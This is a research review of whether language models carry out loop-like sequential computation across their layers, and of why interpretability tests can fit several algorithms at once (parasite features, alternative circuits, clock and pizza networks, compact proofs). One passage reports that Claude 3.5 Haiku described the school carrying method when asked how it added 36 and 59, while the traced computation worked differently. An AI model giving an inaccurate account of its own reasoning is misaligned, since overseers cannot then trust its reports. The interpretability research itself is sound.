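An ordinary language model doesn't repeat any block of layers. If it ran a loop with one step per layer, longer problems should involve later layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this pattern, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the computations in later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. Those layers mostly adjusted the probabilities for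 the next token.

To compare problems of different lengths, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l:

d = Σ_l l·e_l / Σ_l e_l

If a model used deeper layers for longer problems, d should rise. It stayed about the same for questions that required more facts and for harder mathematics problems, with 20 examples at each level. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers also erased the information at one token of an arithmetic problem at a time. Every token mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model handled the operations one after another, some tokens should have stopped mattering sooner.

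Extra layers also did not seem to add new kinds of computation. When the researchers used linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model apparently spreads similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen models of several sizes, including versions trained on the output of a reasoning model, also underuse their depth.

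Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They suspect that the later of these two studies missed an effect because it defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. In their own task, the model has to work out a family relationship from a chain of 2 to 10 statements and answer in one word. In one story, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. The model has to complete "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with "grandson".

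In some of the larger models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed the right answer several layers earlier for shorter stories than for longer ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Patching also suggested that most models used more layers to move information between tokens when the chain was longer. These effects are modest, and Curth and colleagues describe the evidence from pretrained models as limited.

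The effects were clearer after the researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, correct answers to longer stories appeared in later layers. The last position took in the story's final relationship first and its opening one last. The models also combined relationships at intermediate names before they reached the question. But these models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 statements and could no longer produce ordinary text. When the researchers updated only the attention layers, the models kept both abilities but solved long and short stories at similar depths.

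A loop would explain why the models use more layers for longer stories, but so would an associative scan, which also needs more rounds for longer inputs. The number of statements is also an imperfect measure of the steps required. In the example, the running relationship to Kenneth goes from wife to son to grandson and then stays the same, because adding a brother to the chain usually doesn't change the relationship. The trained models paid less attention to such statements. To identify the algorithm, researchers would have to show that some position holds "son" and then "grandson", and that changing one changes the next.

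Training on ordinary text may make models less likely to use their layers this way. Csordás and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, especially when their layers shared weights and they were not trained to predict the wording of the questions. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly did not produce the same change.

### Layers that start as copies

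Developers can also encourage repetition without tying the weights together. In depth growing, they start with a shallow model and duplicate some of its middle layers during training. The copies can then develop separately. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with looped and ordinary ones. The best 1.7-billion-parameter grown model averaged 48.0% on a set of simple tasks, such as copying words and following a series of variable assignments, while an ordinary model of the same size and depth averaged 34.6%.

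In the grown model, the influence of the attention layers rose and fell every four layers, which matched the size of the blocks used to grow it. Models with a looped four-layer block had the same cycle. In both types, the later layers also mattered more than in the ordinary model.

The researchers then ran a four-layer block from the middle of the grown models more than once at test time. This as much as doubled accuracy on a word-copying task, although the models had never trained with a repeated block. One extra run brought most of the gain, two usually gave the best result, and further runs often made the models worse. The ordinary model rarely benefited from extra runs.

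This is some of the best evidence that neighbouring blocks in an untied language model can perform similar operations, but it is less clear what those operations are. If each block carried out one step of a task, running a block again should take the model one step too far, unless it had not yet finished the task. When Kapl and colleagues decoded intermediate layers with the tuned lens, the answers on a variable-assignment task kept improving until later layers in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. This shows when the answer becomes readable, but not whether the model works through the assignments one by one. The repeated block may instead improve a representation that the task depends on.

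### Two facts in a row

The clearest sequential computation in ordinary language models has only two steps. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that models identify the first person in early layers and answer the full question in later ones. The second lookup can therefore come too late. Kohli and colleagues avoided this problem by looping.

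More recent interventions confirm that models use the intermediate result. When Wang and Reid replaced it in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, the answer changed to match the replacement in 52% of their two-hop tests. The model answered 63% of these questions correctly without intervention, so the swap worked about as often as one could expect. The swap worked in 29% of tests in Ouro and 6% in Huginn, but these models also answered fewer of the original questions correctly.

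The order of the two lookups and the effect of the swap show that an intermediate state exists and that the answer depends on it, as a loop requires. They do not show that the same operation produces both results, and two steps are too few to distinguish a general procedure from two separate skills used in sequence.

### Adding without carrying

Language models can also use a quite different method for a task that people solve with a loop. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it gives the answer directly. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model and mapped how its features influence one another.

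The researchers found two pathways that work in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Later features combine the two results, and only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but the traced computation did not work that way.

The example uses two-digit numbers, which have a single carry between columns, so it can't show how a model would handle a long series of carries. The map is also only as accurate as the approximation behind it. Still, the example shows why a correct sum, even with a correct explanation, is poor evidence of a digit-by-digit loop.

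### Text without a known intermediate state

Most of these studies use riddles, sums and family trees because researchers know in advance what the intermediate results should be. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of an invented world of facts, but warns that the results may not carry over to models trained on natural language.

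When a model processes ordinary text, researchers often have no single correct state to look for. Suppose a word problem asks for the total number of pens in three boxes of four and two boxes of five. A model could calculate 12 first, 10 first, or both at once, then add them. If a probe failed to find 12 in an early layer, that would rule out only one of these methods. For the next word of a novel or a news report, nobody could list the possible steps.

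Some researchers therefore judge the internal states by their outcome. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) points out that Huginn's states may not be correct or incorrect in themselves, and counts a sequence of states as correct if it leads to the right answer. Researchers can then study how successful computations differ from failed ones. But this method can't distinguish a loop from a shortcut if both give the right answer.

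Even when researchers know the intermediate result, the model may not represent it in the form they expect. In the riddle about the boot-shaped country, Wang and Reid found Italy in Qwen3.6-27B both as the English word and as a Chinese token, so a search for the English word alone would have missed part of the signal. The Jacobian lens also cannot detect information that is not currently influencing the next token, such as a result the model is keeping for later. If a loop stored its state this way, the lens could miss that state until the model needed it for its answer.

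## Could different algorithms pass the same tests?

Researchers can overlook a state that a model holds, but they can also wrongly conclude that a model runs a particular algorithm.

A claim that a model runs an algorithm has two parts: the algorithm itself, and a map from the model's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. For a running parity, the map might turn any activation above 0.5 into a 1 and any other into a 0. Running the model for one step and then applying the map must give the same value as applying the map first and then running the algorithm for one step:

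map(model step(h)) = algorithm step(map(h))

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if no other combination of algorithm and map passes the same tests. They found that explanations of small networks are almost never identifiable.

### Two ways to compute four-bit parity

A sequential method computes the parity of four bits one bit at a time, while a pairwise method, a small associative scan, combines two pairs.

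| | Sequential | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| First value | s_2 = x_1 XOR x_2 | p = x_1 XOR x_2 |
| Second value | s_3 = s_2 XOR x_3 | q = x_3 XOR x_4 |
| Answer | s_3 XOR x_4 | p XOR q |

The methods agree on all 16 inputs, and s_2 equals p. If researchers found this value in a model and showed that flipping it flips the answer, their evidence would fit both methods equally well.

Researchers can use the second value to tell the algorithms apart. To test whether an activation holds s_3 or q, they run the model on 0 1 1 0, for which the answer is "even", and replace that activation with its value from another input.

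| Input that supplies the activation | If it holds s_3 | If it holds q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 (first bit differs) | Answer changes to "odd" | Answer stays "even" |
| 0 1 1 1 (last bit differs) | Answer stays "even" | Answer changes to "odd" |

The test works because the researchers chose one activation in advance. If they could use any map from activations to variables, they could describe a model that holds s_2, s_3 and x_4 as one that holds p and q, since q = s_2 XOR s_3 XOR x_4. Flipping s_3 would then count as flipping q, and the answer would change as it does in the pairwise method.

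Geiger and colleagues give a similar example for the complement of four-bit parity, where relabelling the variables one-to-one turns one circuit into another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when a model and an algorithm agree under all matching interventions, that agreement may not show where the model represents each variable.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

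Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is two-bit parity. The network was small enough for them to test every subnetwork.

The researchers tested each subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for every way to label the neurons in each subnetwork as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each subnetwork had 536 such labellings on average, which made 45,543 explanations in total.

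The researchers also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. XOR has many formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of two formulas. They found 159 maps for which every swap had the predicted effect, with at least one for each formula.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. More than one explanation remained even when they preferred the simplest. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

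These counts overstate the difficulty for claims about loops, because they treat the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. If two groups of neurons both hold a running parity, the model still keeps a running parity. The matches to two different formulas are more troubling, but two bits have only four combinations, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail.

Evidence from pretrained language models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits that were largely interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports alternatives that were not interchangeable. Researchers who find two circuits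 therefore need to test whether the circuits do the same thing.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues' theorem on unrestricted decoding concerns networks that solve their task. For any algorithm that solves the same task, some map aligns the network perfectly with that algorithm, provided four other conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinguishable. Every layer must also be able to lead to each possible output under some setting of its activations. Finally, the network must have enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

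Different algorithms can pass the same tests because a flexible enough map between activations and an algorithm's variables can compute those variables itself. Every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input from the pattern and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, it can convert the new value into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

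Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers, split into two pairs, and had to decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. With single bits instead of lists, this would be the complement of four-bit parity. Linear maps failed to align the two comparisons with the network's third layer, but non-linear maps aligned them almost perfectly at every layer. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy in a network with random weights.

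The researchers got similar results with Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. Non-linear maps aligned almost perfectly with an algorithm for naming the recipient, even in models with random weights. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training. The non-linear maps also failed on sentences with names that were not in the data used to fit them, probably because they had memorised something about the names in that data.

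### A false carry in Llama

Allowing only linear maps blocks the relabelling in the parity example, because XOR is not linear, but it does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. For 27 + 64, the carry from the ones column is 1 and the answer is 91. If researchers swap in a carry of 0 from 18 + 11, the model should answer 81.

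Rotations of the activations had not produced a working map, so the researchers added a small linear adjustment to two of the rotated coordinates. The swaps then had a strong effect. But when the researchers tried other values for those coordinates, they found two unrelated directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other raised or lowered the model's answer by 10. The map had tied them together, so a change along the first caused a shift along the second. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

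Deleting both coordinates only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model probably did not use them to add, although other components may have compensated for the loss. The researchers could also use the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which would not happen with any correct method of addition. They proved that even pure rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

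This matters for loops because a carry is a loop's state. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao also used such swaps to find evidence for a carry in their binary-increment models. Their comparison with an untrained model does not rule out a parasite feature, because an untrained model may also lack a direction that steers the answer. Deleting the carry's direction from the trained model would be a better check.

### Clocks and pizzas

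Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and used the circle in one of two ways.

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 gives 2. The clock algorithm adds their angles, 240 and 180 degrees, to get 420. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, the angle of 2. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between 8 and 6. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line between 1 and 7, so the position of the midpoint gives the answer. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because pairs with different answers, such as 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, all have their midpoint at the centre.

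This weakness leaves a trace in the scores that the network gives to each possible answer c. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms predict

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Under the pizza algorithm, the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Both inputs also affect the scores in the same way, because the network adds them before doing anything else. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of one depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues measured both properties in two networks that used circles.

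| | Attention fixed to be equal | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects (maximum 100%) | 99% | 33% |
| Independence of the score from the inputs' distance (maximum 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Best match | Pizza | Clock |

When the researchers isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, so a researcher who had tested only that formula might have accepted it.

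The same network ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm side by side. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy and three together gave 91%, because each circle has different opposite pairs. As the researchers mixed in more ordinary attention, training increasingly produced clocks instead of pizzas, and they suspect that some networks in between combine the two. About two thirds of their one-layer networks did not use circles, and the researchers did not work out what those networks do.

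Loops raise the same difficulty, although neither of these algorithms is a loop. A probe for the circle would succeed in both networks, just as a probe for x_1 XOR x_2 would succeed for both ways of computing parity. Researchers therefore have to test a step where the candidate algorithms differ.

### Which replies help with loops

Supporters of causal methods can reply that researchers don't have to allow arbitrary maps. A loop's state has the same meaning at every step, so researchers can fit a map at step 3 and require it to work at step 10. A map that memorised the inputs would be unlikely to pass. This requirement is too strict for a model that stores its state differently at each layer, but it suits looped transformers and written chains of thought.

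Zhou and colleagues swapped whole vectors to show that later states in their looped models depend on earlier ones. This requires no map, so the objections to flexible maps do not apply to their swaps.

Researchers can also require a proposed algorithm to predict the results of new inputs and interventions, such as how the number of passes grows with the input. Correct answers at one input length cannot show which algorithm a network runs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any recurrent network and any chosen number of steps, a network without recurrence can match its behaviour exactly over those steps. In their example with noisy parity units, inputs and outputs alone gave no evidence about which network produced them. Recording a single internal unit distinguished the networks with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

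He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks on running parity, and all reached 100% accuracy. In each network, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the parity well enough for swaps to succeed more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Researchers who studied only one network might have drawn the wrong conclusion about how many units the task requires. But all 30 networks pass a state from one bit to the next by design, so they loop regardless of how many units carry the parity. Training networks from many random starting points shows which parts of an explanation apply beyond a single network.

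The researchers then applied their statistical method to language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they registered which attention heads they claimed were sufficient for a task and how many interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and for 89% of those the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. The method guards against claims that pass by chance. When the researchers used only the raw result on 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time. But showing that a set of heads is sufficient doesn't show which algorithm runs in them, and the same heads could run either a loop or a scan.

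Compact proofs set a higher standard, because researchers must use the claimed mechanism to prove a guarantee about how well the model performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models did this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attended to. A proof based on this mechanism assumes the worst possible value for everything the explanation leaves out.

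| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input tested | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| The full mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The full mechanism lets the proof use about 67 million times less computation than testing every input, but it leaves much of the models' accuracy unexplained. Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers can rank two explanations even when both give valid guarantees, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did for networks that multiply permutations.

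A proof could show that one update of the loop turns every state and input into the right next state, then extend this to any number of steps. It would also have to show that small errors do not build up. Gross and colleagues had trouble with this even in one layer, where combining the worst cases for several matrices gave an error bound far larger than the actual error. Compact proofs are a promising standard for loops, but they are not yet practical for large models.

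Finally, researchers could accept several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if the explanations are useful for predicting and controlling a model. This approach also works well when the explanations differ only in which neurons hold the state, or when one explanation treats two updates as a single larger update. It works less well for choosing between a loop and a scan, because they differ in how much of the computation must happen in sequence.
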